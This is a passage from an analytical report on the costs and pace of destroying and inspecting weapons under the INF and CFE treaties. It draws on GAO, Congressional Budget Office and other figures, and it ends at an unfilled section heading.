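The same study gives enough detail to reconstruct the cost of a single elimination inspection. It assumes a team of 10 to 15 Americans, whether they were inspecting in the Soviet Union or escorting Soviet inspectors at home, and a visit of 21 days. It charges $250 a day for each member of the military and doubles the number of days to allow for preparation, debriefing and rest:

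cost = people × days × 2 × $250 + transport

Ten people for 21 days come to $105,000, and fifteen people come to just under $160,000. Transport adds $45,000 to $80,000 for a trip to the Soviet Union, or $30,000 to $80,000 for hosting a Soviet team. An elimination inspection therefore cost the United States about $150,000 to $240,000 to carry out and $135,000 to $240,000 to host, in 1990 dollars.

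At these unit costs, OSIA's 129 visits to Soviet elimination sites would have cost $19 million to $31 million, close to the estimated total of $15 million to $30 million. The Congressional Budget Office expected 110 to 130 inspections of Soviet eliminations and 60 to 80 of American ones. The actual numbers were within those ranges, at 129 and, by Harahan's count, 64.

The 21 days look too long for some visits, though, given Lajoie's 48-hour weekends at Davis-Monthan and the ten days that Boyd planned for. Ten escorts on a ten-day visit would cost $50,000 before transport, less than half the cost for 21 days.

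The cost of hosting inspectors per missile depended heavily on how many missiles were destroyed during each visit. At Davis-Monthan, with about 26 missiles per visit, hosting would have cost roughly $5,000 to $9,000 per missile even at the full 21-day price. If the Air Force had cut up only one missile per visit, it would have cost $135,000 or more per missile.

The host country paid for the visiting inspectors' meals, lodging and local travel, and for its own escorts. The inspecting country paid its inspectors and covered their flights to the designated airport. Each country also built its own destruction sites and paid for any changes to its bases. The two governments had no shared fund for these costs, and neither charged the other for destroying its missiles. Krass notes that the Soviet Union carried out its larger program without outside aid.

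It is less clear who paid for what at the two permanently monitored plants. The treaty charged the inspecting country for the monitoring. The Congressional Budget Office, describing the INF Treaty together with several later ones, says the host builds the fences, roads and inspectors' housing, while the inspecting country supplies its own sensors. Under either account, the United States would have paid for the security work around Magna, because that work protected American secrets.

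Hosting inspections tends to cost more than conducting them, according to Krass. A base has to hide or cover legitimate secrets before foreign inspectors arrive, and the host assumes that most of the inspectors are trained intelligence officers. The budget estimates for short-notice inspections are $1 million to $10 million a year to host them and $1 million to $2 million a year to conduct them.

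The money also tended to arrive late. Boyd recalled that in the early days his office "operated on promises." Travis Air Force Base in California lent it vehicles and a block of guest rooms for six weeks, trusting that OSIA would pay later. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), concluded from such cases in *Arms Control* (1991) that a treaty of this kind needs money for start-up work before ratification, and trained inspectors, escorts and linguists four to six months before it takes effect. GAO added that private contractors whose property would be affected by a proposal (Hercules was one) should have a chance to respond.

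### What the work actually cost

GAO published those findings in September 1991, four months after the last missile was destroyed. Krass takes the best available figure for actual spending from the same report. The Army and Air Force spent $128 million destroying the 846 missiles, or about $151,000 each.

The Pershings took 84 percent of the money. Dividing it by type gives two very different unit costs.

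| Missile | Number | Share of the $128 million | Cost per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing 1A and Pershing II | 403 | About $107.5 million | About $267,000 |
| Ground-launched cruise missile | 443 | About $20.5 million | About $46,000 |

Krass attributes much of the Pershings' cost to flying their stages back from West Germany, but this cannot be the whole explanation. In Richter's tables, 132 Pershing IIs were in West Germany in November 1987, and every American Pershing 1A was already in the United States. About 325 cruise missiles were in Europe and also had to cross the Atlantic. A Pershing was much heavier to transport, which must account for some of the difference in cost. But a Pershing also had to be burned on a stand and then crushed, while a drained cruise missile only had to be sawed apart. Burning the fuel probably added at least as much to the difference as the flights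 did.

The $128 million is near the top of the Congressional Budget Office's range of $55 million to $135 million. It covers Army and Air Force spending on destruction, while the budget office's range appears to also include escorting the Soviet inspectors. At the unit costs above, 64 escort missions would add $9 million to $15 million, so the comparable total may exceed the range. Krass does not give the price year of the $128 million, so the comparison is approximate, but a year or two of inflation would not change it much.

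Monitoring, on the other hand, came in well below the estimates.

| Item | Congressional Budget Office, 1990 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring both plants, per year | $30 million to $50 million | $12.4 million (GAO, in 1989 dollars) |
| Short-notice inspections of Soviet sites, 1991 to 2001 | $10 million to $20 million | $7.5 million (GAO) |
| All monitoring over 13 years | $641 million to $1,216 million | $490 million (Institute for Defense Analyses, 1992) |

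These comparisons come from Krass, who concludes that on-site inspection has consistently cost less than forecast. The evidence supports a weaker version of that claim, because part of the difference is due to accounting. The budget estimates include military staff at $250 a day. GAO's figures leave out the salaries of full-time military personnel, some full-time civilians and everyone on temporary duty, and GAO warns that agencies did not always record treaty costs separately. The figures also omit the FBI's work to counter spying and the State Department's support for inspectors abroad.

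Krass suggests that hidden costs of this sort typically add a few percent, but one of his footnotes points to much more at OSIA, the agency that did most of the inspecting. It cites Gregory Govan, a former OSIA director, who said in 1995 that the agency had a budget of under $100 million and also used about $30 million worth of military staff whose salaries it did not pay. Those salaries alone were equal to at least 30 percent of its budget.

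The GAO and Congressional Budget Office figures for short-notice inspections are close when compared per inspection. GAO's $7.5 million works out to $60,000 for each of the 125 inspections that the treaty allowed the United States in those ten years. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated $22,000 to $115,000 per inspection, a range with $60,000 near its middle. The office's annual totals were higher partly because it rounded them to whole millions.

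The saving at the two plants looks more real. Most of the Americans at Votkinsk worked for a Hughes company under contract, so their pay would normally appear in the contract price rather than in the military payroll. The estimates were also based on the United States needing 50 to 60 people at a time to host 30 Soviet inspectors at Magna, but in 1989 Lajoie had about 30 people there. Even at the lower figure, monitoring the two plants cost more than ten times as much each year as a full set of short-notice inspections. Krass doubts that the monitoring was worth the cost, and later treaties relied on it much less.

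OSIA's own budget also appears to have been smaller than expected. According to Harahan, planners expected the agency to need more than $120 million a year for the INF Treaty alone, and up to 400 staff. It had 241 people in 1990 and 517 in 1991, but by then it was also preparing for the CFE Treaty, START and treaties on nuclear testing and chemical weapons. Krass says that about $4 million was roughly 8 percent of its budget for fiscal year 1995, which implies a total near $50 million for all its treaties. Adding Govan's $30 million for salaries not covered by that budget would bring the total to about $80 million, still well below what planners had expected for the INF Treaty alone.

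Planners therefore overestimated the cost of monitoring and underestimated the cost of physically destroying missiles. Governments could reduce monitoring costs as they gained experience and trust, but they had less room to reduce destruction costs, because the treaty fixed the procedure and the fuel had to be burned regardless of political relations.

### The price of the missiles themselves

Destroying the missiles cost far less than buying them. GAO's *INF Treaty* (1988) puts the cost of the Pershing II program at $2.60 billion through fiscal year 1987 and that of the cruise missile program at $3.45 billion, including research, construction and modifications. Procurement alone cost about $6 million per cruise missile, including its share of launchers and support equipment. The Air Force spent about $46,000 to destroy each one, less than 1 percent of the procurement cost.

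The Air Force planned to reuse more than $550 million worth of the equipment it had bought, including 76 launch control centers worth about $6 million each. The Navy was to receive $114 million worth of cruise missile parts for its own sea-launched version, which the treaty did not cover. The Army expected to keep radios, trucks, generators and tool kits but had not yet worked out their value.

Getting rid of the missiles also saved their running costs. The Defense Department expected to avoid $219 million of spending in fiscal year 1988 and $240 million in 1989, and the Army expected to avoid $1.2 billion on the Pershing program by September 1995. According to Krass, the Congressional Budget Office told the Senate in 1988 that savings could reach $1.1 billion a year. GAO points out that the Defense Department's estimate does not subtract the cost of destruction or inspection, and that the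 soldiers counted as savings would move to other jobs and stay on the payroll. Still, on the Defense Department's lower figures, the spending avoided in the first year exceeded the entire $128 million cost of destroying the missiles.

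## Fifty thousand weapons in 40 months under the CFE Treaty

The CFE states reduced about 50,000 weapons in the 40 months ending on 17 November 1995. This was about 41 a day, or about 17 times as fast as the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed missiles under the INF Treaty. Most of the equipment was steel that crews could cut with torches, and they could work whether or not foreign inspectors were watching.

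### How many weapons, and how many destroyed

*The CFE Treaty*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), and Wallner give slightly different totals for the same date.

| Category | FAS | Wallner |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | More than 19,200 | 18,295 |
| Armored combat vehicles | More than 18,600 | 17,435 |
| Artillery pieces | More than 9,800 | 9,349 |
| Combat aircraft | More than 2,200 | 2,096 |
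| Attack helicopters | More than 370 | 249 |
| Total | 50,170 | 47,424 |

The larger total is less exact than it looks because it is the sum of the five rounded figures above it. Wallner's total is 95 percent of what the treaty required, which implies a requirement of about 49,900. FAS says the states as a group did more than the treaty required, although six former Soviet republics missed their own quotas. Lachowski's review of 1995 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Conventional arms control and security cooperation in Europe*, gives a third count of nearly 50,000.

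Some of the difference may come from the Soviet naval infantry and coastal defense forces. According to GAO's *Nations' Treaty Compliance and U.S. Cost Control* (1993), Russia and Ukraine had to reduce 3,738 weapons from these forces on top of their ordinary liability, and not every count includes them. But these were all ground weapons, so they can't explain why the aircraft and helicopter figures also differ. Either total gives an average of between 39 and 41 weapons a day.

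Reductions continued after the deadline, and the total had passed 58,000 by the treaty's first review conference in May 1996 (FAS; Zellner and Dunay 1998, *When the Past Meets the Future*). If that total covers the same weapons as the 50,170, another 7,800 were destroyed in six months, or about 43 a day, so the pace hardly changed. If it also includes weapons that Russia destroyed east of the Urals, outside the treaty area, the pace after the deadline was lower. Watson (2020) puts the number of weapons destroyed because of the treaty, including in later years, at more than 70,000.

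None of these totals separates weapons that were destroyed from weapons that states converted, reclassified or put on display. Most were probably destroyed, since FAS calls destruction the primary method and conversion was expensive. A 1994 survey published in Korean by South Korea's unification ministry (통일원) reports that the Czech army hoped to sell converted T-55 tanks abroad, but that the cost kept most other countries from trying something similar. Reclassification applied only to aircraft and helicopters, which made up about 5 percent of the total. Even if all of them had kept flying, the total would still include 47,600 ground weapons.

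The fall in a country's holdings is a worse measure of destruction than its number of reductions. Between July 1992 and November 1995, the states' combined declared holdings fell by 64,854 weapons, according to FAS's *Residual Levels*, about 14,700 more than the number of reductions. Armies had also withdrawn weapons from Europe and exported some. American holdings in the treaty area fell by 8,128, but the United States destroyed only 643 weapons under the treaty and sent most of the others home or gave them to allies.

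### A slow start and a rush before each deadline

The former Warsaw Pact states had about twice as many weapons to reduce as NATO did. In June 1993 their declared liabilities came to 35,696, so they had to complete 8,924 reductions, a quarter of the total, by mid-November. According to Lachowski's *Conventional arms control and security co-operation in Europe*, SIPRI's review of 1993, they had made more than 11,500 reductions by the deadline. Subtracting the reductions GAO recorded from their reports for the first three quarters of the first reduction year leaves about 5,200 for the fourth.

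| Quarter ending | Items reduced by former Warsaw Pact states | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February 1993 | 1,437 | 15 |
| 15 May 1993 | 1,780 | 20 |
| 15 August 1993 | 3,106 | 34 |
| Mid-November 1993 | About 5,200 | 56 |

The first figure includes the few items these states reduced during the baseline period. At that rate, the group would have reached only 64 percent of its target. By the fourth quarter it was working more than three times as fast, and it finished the year about 2,600 items ahead.

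Simpler procedures may have sped up destruction. At the request of Russia, Ukraine and Romania, the treaty states approved cheaper and quicker ways to destroy tanks and armored vehicles. The unification ministry's survey dates these decisions to May, June and October 1993, which is consistent with the timing of the acceleration. But the deadline was also getting closer, and the quarterly figures can't show which mattered more.

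In December 1993, GAO warned that even the faster rate would be too slow for the 1994 and 1995 deadlines. This was true of the third-quarter rate of 3,106 items. If the group had met its first target exactly, it would have had 26,772 items left, or 3,347 a quarter for two years. But the rush in the fourth quarter left only about 24,200 items, or 3,025 a quarter, slightly below the third-quarter rate.

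The target was uncertain because the eight former Soviet republics in the treaty had not agreed on who owned what. Together they had declared 3,469 fewer reductions than the Soviet Union had promised. Fighting in the Caucasus made counting harder, and FAS's *Reduction Years* reports that nobody claimed some of the broken equipment Russian troops left behind. Adding the 3,469 missing reductions would have raised the November 1993 target by about 870, and the republics would still have exceeded it.

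For all 30 states together, the pace did not keep rising after the first year.

| By mid-November | Cumulative total | During the year | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 17,450 | 17,450 | 48 |
| 1994 | 36,200 | 18,750 | 51 |
| 1995 | 50,170 | 13,970 | 38 |

The first daily average assumes that all 17,450 items were eliminated in the 12-month reduction year. Over the full 16 months from July 1992, the average would be 36 a day. The 1994 total comes from the unification ministry and includes naval and coastal defense weapons. Wallner gives a total of about 35,000, which would lower the second year's daily average to 48, the same as the first year's.

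The third year was slower because there was less left to do. *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty*, a British government written answer in Hansard, lists what each country still had to destroy as of November 1994. The list adds up to 13,636 items, 10,333 of them belonging to former Warsaw Pact states. Russia had the most left (2,291), followed by Romania (2,069) and Germany (1,465). Adding the 36,200 items already reduced gives 49,836, very close to the requirement that Wallner's percentage implies.

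The states eliminated about 35, 37 and 28 percent of their eventual total in the first, second and third years, while the treaty's deadlines required 25, 35 and 40 percent.

The pace of destruction in the East varied much more than the yearly averages show. On 29 June 1994, a British minister gave figures for each category that add up to 13,283 items destroyed by the former Warsaw Pact states (Hansard, 1994). That is only about 1,800 more than in mid-November 1993, or about eight a day. The unification ministry's survey puts the group's total at 23,800 by the next deadline, which would mean about 75 a day from July to November. The minister's figures may have been out of date or have left out conversions, so the real contrast was probably smaller.

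The Eastern states also seem to have made very few reductions over the following winter, though, partly because Belarus stopped work in February. They had made about 70 percent of their reductions by November 1994, judging by the 23,800 items done and the 10,333 still to do, and Wallner gives the same figure for the end of March 1995. NATO countries had reached 90 percent by March and had much less to rush through at the end.

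### The sites and what they could handle

A published count of the reduction sites is hard to find. GAO says nine countries carried out all the former Warsaw Pact's reductions up to November 1993. Each was allowed 20 sites, for a maximum of 180, but the actual number was probably far lower. Some countries shared sites, such as the military repair works at Trencin in Slovakia, which both the Czechs and the Slovaks used.

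The speed of individual sites roughly indicates how many sites the group needed. At Dabrowa Gornicza in southern Poland, crews used an eight-ton wrecking ball to smash 43 T-55 tanks in three days in October 1992, about 14 a day. FAS describes the method as cheap and efficient, although the tanks had to sit on a special pad, which the Poles patented, because an ordinary surface broke after three or four drops.

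Those three days don't include the time crews spent taking the tanks apart before the American inspectors arrived, partly to make them easier to transport and partly because separated parts smashed better. Even so, the site worked faster than Poland needed. Polish tank holdings fell by 1,130 over the 40 months, which is less than 80 days' work at the Dabrowa Gornicza rate.

Trencin was slower, judging by the inspection dates. On 1 September 1993, an American team recorded 50 OT-64 armored personnel carriers there waiting to be cut up. On 28 September, a Hungarian team confirmed that 44 OT-64s, apparently from the same batch, had been cut up. That is at least 1.6 a day, because the crews may have finished well before the Hungarian team arrived.

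In their busiest quarter, the former Warsaw Pact states reduced about 56 items a day. That would have taken four sites working at Dabrowa Gornicza's rate, or about 35 at Trencin's. Few sites can have been busy every day, so a few dozen is a reasonable guess for the whole group.

The figures for Russia also suggest that the sites had spare capacity. According to the unification ministry's survey, Russia had reduced 7,464 items by November 1994, or just under nine a day since July 1992. If it had used all 20 of its permitted sites throughout, each would have handled less than half an item a day. Either Russia used far fewer sites or its sites stood idle most of the time.

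### Two visits for each batch

INF inspectors watched the destruction of every missile. That would have been very difficult under the CFE Treaty, with 41 items destroyed a day across a continent. CFE inspectors usually made two short visits to each batch instead. The host country told them in advance the last day they could see the items intact, and the first team came by then to record the serial numbers. According to FAS, the team might stay to watch crews cut up one or two items before leaving. At the end of the reporting period, the same team or another one came to check the serial numbers on the pieces against the recorded list.

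The host had to show each turret with its own hull and main gun so that inspectors could be sure they were counting whole tanks. It could not put all the turrets in one pile and all the hulls in another.

By 17 July 1993, NATO teams had carried out 264 reduction inspections, according to GAO. The former Warsaw Pact states had reduced roughly 5,300 items by then, if they worked at an even pace through the third quarter. That is about 20 items per inspection, or 40 per batch if each batch got two visits. American inspectors describe batches of about that size: 43 tanks at Dabrowa Gornicza, 50 personnel carriers at Trencin, and 53 mixed items at Szabadszallas in Hungary.

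Inspection teams had up to nine members. If each of the two visits took two days, a batch of 40 items needed up to 36 inspector-days, or 0.9 per item, compared with about seven for each Soviet missile under the INF Treaty. Both figures leave out travel and preparation. The two-day visit is an assumption, but each visit would have to last more than two weeks for a tank to take as much inspection time as a missile.

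NATO countries also divided the inspections among themselves. A NATO committee scheduled them, and the results went into a shared database called VERITY. NATO's policy was to witness all destruction in the former Warsaw Pact states. Britain had led 46 missions to reduction sites there by June 1994, according to Hansard. OSIA had led 142 reduction inspections by November 1995, according to FAS.

The United States also sent inspectors, usually one at a time, on teams that its allies led. GAO reports that Americans therefore saw "almost every piece" of equipment that the former Warsaw Pact states reduced in the first year. FAS says they joined only about 70 percent of reduction inspections. Both could be true, because an American who attended either of the two visits to a batch would have seen the equipment. GAO thought the United States was joining more inspections than it needed to and suggested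 that it could skip a quarter of the reduction inspections its allies led.

NATO's reductions got much less scrutiny. By July 1993, the former Warsaw Pact states had inspected NATO reductions only about 60 times, and the NATO members had agreed not to inspect each other. Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova carried out no inspections during the 40 months, according to Wallner. So the evidence that reductions took place is much stronger for the East than for the West.

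The Eastern states did inspect each other, which unexpectedly left NATO teams with less to check. When an American-led team arrived at Trencin to confirm the destruction of 50 OT-64s, it found that the Hungarians had confirmed 44 of them nine days earlier. In several such cases, the host had scrapped the pieces after the first inspection, so NATO had nothing to inspect. The treaty allowed states to inspect others in their own group, so NATO could only try to make these inspections unnecessary. From early 1993, it offered Eastern inspectors places on its teams, and by May 1994 there had been 52 joint teams at reduction sites, according to the unification ministry's survey.

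The Eastern states kept inspecting each other despite the offer. NATO countries then started sending inspectors to join Eastern teams, but the United States held back because it feared encouraging more of these inspections. FAS's *Multinational Teams* dates the first American participation to 15 May 1994, when a Marine major joined a Bulgarian team in Romania.

### Disputed tanks and late notices

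Few inspections led to a formal dispute. FAS counts more than 2,500 CFE inspections of all kinds by November 1995, fewer than 50 of them with disputes. Wallner puts the total at 2,351. Nobody has a complete list, because VERITY recorded only inspections by NATO countries until June 1994. On 110 American missions to reduction sites, team leaders declared four "ambiguities", meaning problems that the two sides had not settled on the spot. All four were about how the host had presented the equipment.

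The first was at Dabrowa Gornicza, where the 43 T-55s lay in stacks of parts when Lieutenant Colonel Edward Gallagher's team arrived on 26 October 1992. Gallagher objected that his inspectors couldn't tell whether the stacks were 43 tanks or spare parts. If they were spares, Poland could have claimed 43 reductions and kept 43 working tanks. The Poles replied that taking the tanks apart had practical advantages. The inspectors recorded the components' serial numbers and stayed for all three days it took to smash them.

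FAS says the team confirmed all 43 reductions. GAO, apparently describing the same case, says inspectors could not confirm that the parts had come from complete tanks. Perhaps the inspectors were sure that everything they saw had been destroyed but less sure what it had been before. Poland later began showing its equipment assembled.

The same disagreement came up at Novy Jicin in the Czech Republic in March 1994. Workers there had already taken apart 15 T-55s and begun on 14 more when the Americans arrived for the first visit. The Czechs argued that it was enough to have all the parts in one place. Taking tanks apart early suited the workshops, but inspectors needed to see them whole first.

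Other disputes arose because the equipment did not match the official photographs. In November 1993, Gallagher found that 10 of 38 OT-62 personnel carriers at Trencin had no turrets. The Slovaks said that only one version of the vehicle had a turret, but the photographs they had exchanged under the treaty showed a turret. The states later resolved this by adding "OT-62, without turret" to the list of recognized equipment. Paperwork settled another question immediately. Eighteen old T-34 tanks in Hungary had no breech blocks (the parts that close the back of the gun), but the Hungarians produced records showing that a factory had destroyed 86 breech blocks in 1989, and Gallagher accepted this.

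GAO found more serious gaps between what countries claimed and what they could show. One unnamed country said it had destroyed 60 tanks but properly showed inspectors the remains of only 39. Another sent two notices too late for NATO teams to get there, so the teams could not confirm the destruction of 20 tanks and 42 artillery pieces. Inspectors who miss the first of the two visits have no list of their own to compare with the pieces after the cutting. The late notices came in the first months of the program, when several new governments had few arms control experts. Some had no diplomats in Western Europe to pass on their notices, so they sent them through Moscow or American embassies, or by fax.

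In November 1993, GAO considered hundreds of the about 11,500 claimed reductions questionable, or between 2 and 8 percent. That is a worse record than four ambiguities in 110 missions would suggest, because a single inspection could cover dozens of tanks and no dispute could arise where an inspection never took place. American officials had still not decided whether to accept the questionable items when GAO finished its review.

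## Destruction by contract: American tanks in Italy and Germany's inherited weapons

The United States and Germany both paid firms to destroy surplus weapons under the CFE Treaty, so their costs are easier to trace than those of most other CFE states. The American contract was small but well documented. Germany's program was many times larger, and its official figures are inconsistent.

### 632 tanks at Buccino

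When the CFE treaty took effect, the United States had to reduce its holdings by 2,382 weapons, 1,898 of them tanks. It met this entire obligation by giving about 2,800 tanks, armored vehicles and guns to Greece, Norway, Portugal, Spain and Turkey. More than 600 M-47 tanks, an early-1950s model, remained in Italy, and the Defense Department had already hired a contractor to destroy them.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Italian contractors cut up 632 M-47s at Buccino, in southern Italy, between 28 January and 12 November 1993. The US Army depot at Germersheim in Germany handled the other seven M-47s and four M-44 howitzers. Each tank needed cuts through the breech ring, the gun tube, the hull, and one of the trunnions (the pivots that hold the gun). A Russian team came to Buccino to inspect the severed guns.

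The Italian crews averaged 2.2 tanks a day over more than nine months. The rate at Dabrowa Gornicza in Poland was much higher, at 14 a day, but that average covers only three days.

GAO (1993) puts the cost of destroying all 643 weapons at about $5.5 million, or $8,500 each, mostly committed in fiscal year 1992. GAO separately counts the cost of the officials who managed the program and the escorts for foreign inspectors. In 1990 the Congressional Budget Office had forecast a cost of $5,000 to $20,000 per CFE item in 1990 dollars. Adjusted for inflation of about 7 percent over the next two years, the actual cost was about $8,000, in the lowest quarter of that range. It was less than a fifth of what the Air Force paid to destroy a cruise missile under the INF Treaty.

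### What two months cost

In September 1992, the Defense Department agreed to pay the contractor about $1 million extra to finish the Italian tanks two months sooner, by the treaty's first deadline in November 1993. GAO does not say whether its $5.5 million figure includes this surcharge, but it probably does, because the agencies committed nearly all their money for destruction and transfers in that fiscal year. If so, the original price was about $4.5 million, or $7,000 per weapon, and the surcharge added 22 percent.

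The work at Buccino took 289 days. If it had started on the same date and finished two months later, it would have taken about 350 days, at 1.8 tanks a day. The United States paid 22 percent more for a rate about 21 percent higher, so the price rose roughly in proportion to the speed. This is only one contract, though, and the contractor knew about the new schedule four months before cutting the first tank. A rush ordered halfway through might have cost more, and the price of working a fifth faster is a poor guide to the price of working five times faster.

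The United States rushed out of legal caution. Under the official American and NATO interpretation, the transfers to allies were enough, so it did not have to destroy anything by November 1993. But under an obscure alternative reading, it had to destroy a quarter of 1,898 tanks, or about 475, by then, however many it gave away. No other country had ever proposed this reading, and a Defense Department official told GAO that several countries would probably have failed to meet it. The department followed it anyway, on legal advice, to keep an impeccable compliance record.

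GAO objected that officials had not considered the cost when they made this decision, and it counted the full $1 million as avoidable. The department had some justification, though, because the surcharge was less than 1 percent of U.S. spending on the treaty and American inspectors were then holding Poland and others to the exact wording of the rules.

But the original schedule would probably have met the treaty's requirement even on the strict reading. At a steady pace, the contractor would have destroyed about 520 tanks by the November deadline, or about 500 if the surcharge paid for an earlier start rather than faster cutting. The United States therefore seems to have spent $1 million to destroy the last 110 to 130 tanks before a deadline that did not apply to them on either reading.

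### Where the $134 million went

GAO estimated that the United States would spend $134.4 million on the CFE Treaty in fiscal years 1992 to 1994.

| Activity | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Program management | 38.2 | 28% |
| Inspection and escort missions | 33.2 | 25% |
| US share of NATO's equipment transfer and destruction program | About 21 | 16% |
| Data management and equipment | 14.5 | 11% |
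| Preparation and training | 9.2 | 7% |
| Policy and negotiation | 8.4 | 6% |
| Destroying 643 weapons | About 5.5 | 4% |
| Verification technology and other costs | 4.5 | 3% |

Inspection cost six times as much as destruction, and management seven times as much. The ratios were this high because the United States destroyed few weapons of its own but helped inspect reductions across half of Europe. A country like Romania, with thousands of weapons to cut up and few inspections to carry out, would have spent a much larger share of its budget on destruction.

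Giving weapons away was not much cheaper than destroying them. The American share of the NATO program works out to about $7,500 for each weapon the United States transferred, only $1,000 less than it paid to destroy one. The comparison is rough, because the program also helped fund other members' reductions. The recipients also had to destroy their own older weapons, so some of the destruction moved to Greece or Turkey.

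The real total was higher than $134.4 million, because the CIA gave GAO no figures. The other agencies together had reported about $96 million. GAO found almost $39 million more, mostly pay for the equivalent of 160 full-time staff whom the agencies had left out. The interagency committee that set treaty policy did not collect cost figures, and GAO recommended giving it a financial monitor.

Two other cautious policies cost more than the rush at Buccino. OSIA flew to short-notice inspections on military aircraft because booking commercial seats might have alerted the host early. This added $3 million in the first year. Placing Americans on inspection teams led by allies cost another $2 million. GAO's percentages imply about 120 to 170 of these trips, at $12,000 to $17,000 each. Sending one American to an ally's inspection therefore cost more than destroying a tank, although one trip could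 cover dozens of weapons.

The Congressional Budget Office had forecast one-time CFE costs of $105 million to $780 million, plus $25 million to $100 million a year. Excluding inspection flights, which had not begun by 1993, the forecast for the one-time costs and the first two years was roughly $100 million to $750 million. Actual spending was near the bottom of that range. Part of the gap arises because the forecast also covered closing and reorganizing American bases in Europe.

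### How many weapons Germany destroyed

At reunification in October 1990, the West German armed forces took over the entire arsenal of the East German army. *An Army Surplus* (Nassauer, 1995) lists 2,342 tanks, 6,639 armored vehicles, 2,465 artillery pieces, 394 combat aircraft and about 300,000 tons of ammunition. United Germany accepted the CFE limits that negotiators had intended for West Germany alone, so it had the second-largest reduction liability, after Russia.

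| Category | Reduction liability | Scrapped by end of 1993 | Further items under contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 2,834 | 956 or 1,432 | 959 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 5,304 | 2,074 or 2,087 | 2,014 |
| Artillery | 2,006 | 814 or 842 | 290 |
| Combat aircraft | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| Total | 10,284 | 3,984 or 4,501 | 3,263 |

The table has two figures for items scrapped because the government gave parliament two sets of numbers in early 1994, and their tank totals differ by 476. Nassauer suspects that the Defense Ministry was deliberately opaque. Over three years, the ministry also gave five different totals for the military sites it had taken over, ranging from 2,235 to 3,320.

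The contracts and the items already scrapped total between 7,247 and 7,764 weapons. Later contracts covered some of the remaining 2,500 to 3,000, but Germany also sold or gave weapons to allies and set some aside as targets for its own troops. The number destroyed was therefore probably between 7,200 and 10,300. According to the Federation of American Scientists, German holdings fell by 13,701 between July 1992 and November 1995, but that figure includes weapons that left the country.

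Soon after German crews began cutting, Russian troops still stationed in eastern Germany began destroying more than 2,000 armored vehicles of their own, according to an Associated Press report in The Independent. Counting from 17 July 1992, Germany scrapped 7.5 to 8.5 weapons a day through 1993, and an average of 7 to 10 a day over the whole period to the end of May 1995. It then announced that it had finished, more than five months early.

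Germany destroyed its oldest weapons first. It scrapped T-55s before the newer T-72s, and all 140 aircraft it destroyed were older MiG-21s. Nassauer suggests that old weapons were cheaper to destroy and newer ones were easier to sell.

### Rockensussra and the other contractors

Germany could not start quickly because in 1990 it had only a few small or experimental plants that could destroy weapons within its environmental laws. Most of the arsenal sat under guard while firms built new plants. VEBEG, a state-owned company, took over surplus weapons to sell or scrap, and one of its subsidiaries guarded the depots. Elbe-Flugzeugwerke, an aircraft company in Dresden, scrapped the MiG-21s.

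The best-documented tank-scrapping plant is at Rockensussra, a village in Thuringia. Krauss-Maffei Wegmann (2016), the tank manufacturer that bought the plant that year, says it and its predecessors had scrapped about 16,000 military vehicles since 1991, or about 640 a year (1.8 a day). The total includes more than 1,800 tanks and almost 6,000 other armored vehicles, so over half were presumably trucks and other unarmored vehicles.

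Press accounts blur this distinction. IBTimes UK credits the plant with over 15,000 "tanks and other armoured vehicles", about twice as many as the owner's breakdown allows. StrategyPage's *Peace Time* (2009) says a small German firm, evidently the same one, had dismantled over 14,000 armored vehicles in 18 years, about half of them East German. If the plant had in fact dismantled 14,000 vehicles of all kinds by then, it averaged 2.1 a day until 2009 and only 0.8 a day over the next seven years. The rate probably fell because surplus vehicles ran short, so the long-run average understates the plant's capacity.

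Rockensussra cannot have scrapped all the German tanks. It scrapped about 1,800 tanks over 25 years, including some from other countries, while Germany had scrapped or contracted to scrap 1,900 to 2,400 by the end of 1993. A full list of the German sites is hard to find. At Buccino's rate of 2.2 tanks a day, Germany would have needed four or five plants working throughout the period, well below the treaty's limit of 20 sites at once.

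### Cost per vehicle and income from scrap

Wallner's estimate of more than 100 million marks for the German reductions is at least 9,700 marks per weapon if Germany destroyed 10,300 weapons, or 13,800 if it destroyed 7,250. At about 1.6 marks to the dollar, that is roughly $6,000 to $8,600, close to the American figure. The match is weak evidence, because Wallner gives only a minimum and does not say what the estimate covers.

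Nassauer's figures are much larger. By the end of 1993, Germany had spent 733 million marks on destroying East German military material of all kinds and 170 million on storing and guarding it. The 733 million paid for destroying 109,100 tons of ammunition, among other things, as well as 4,000 to 4,500 heavy weapons. Dividing it by the number of heavy weapons gives more than 160,000 marks each, which overstates the cost of destroying one.

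Nassauer reports that Germany's draft 1995 budget set aside 219 million marks for CFE destruction, though another passage gives 178 million for destroying weapons. Germany had only 1,465 items left to destroy in November 1994, so even the lower figure works out to more than 120,000 marks per item. That is so far above the American price that the money probably covered other work too. The cost per German vehicle may well have been higher than Wallner's minimum implies, but these accounts do not show by how much.

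Storing the weapons cost Germany about 4.4 million marks a month, and officials concluded that getting rid of them sooner would lower the total cost. In 1994 they began offering entire storage sites to firms willing to empty them and scrap the contents, while the government paid for the guards. Storage costs cannot justify the American surcharge, though. Germany's monthly bill covered an entire army's equipment, so guarding 130 tanks at Buccino for another two months would have cost a tiny fraction of $1 million.

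The German government hoped to pay for the destruction by selling East German equipment. It expected to earn about 1.5 billion marks by 1997, roughly what it expected dismantling to cost. By the end of 1993 it had spent 903 million marks on destruction and storage and had earned 595 million, or 338 million by another official count. Nassauer gives no separate figure for scrap metal.

Selling a working tank was far more attractive than scrapping it. Just before reunification, the East German government agreed to sell 1,200 T-55s for $10,000 each, although the deal probably fell through. At that price, selling a tank instead of paying $8,500 to destroy it would have left the seller $18,500 better off.

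A later Italian program gives a clearer figure for scrap. Army Technology reports that Italy destroyed M113 armored personnel carriers by methods that met CFE rules and earned more than €3 million net from eight million kilograms of scrap. That is about €0.38 per kilogram, or roughly €4,000 for an 11-ton vehicle. However, the M113's hull is aluminum, which is worth much more per kilogram than steel.

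GAO mentions no scrap income from Buccino. The 632 tanks there weighed more than 40 tons each, or over 25,000 tons in all. Even at an assumed $50 a ton, the metal would have been worth about $1.3 million, nearly a quarter of what the United States paid to destroy its 643 weapons. If the contractor kept the metal, its value may already have lowered the contract price.

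## Reductions that missed the deadline: Russia, Belarus and Ukraine

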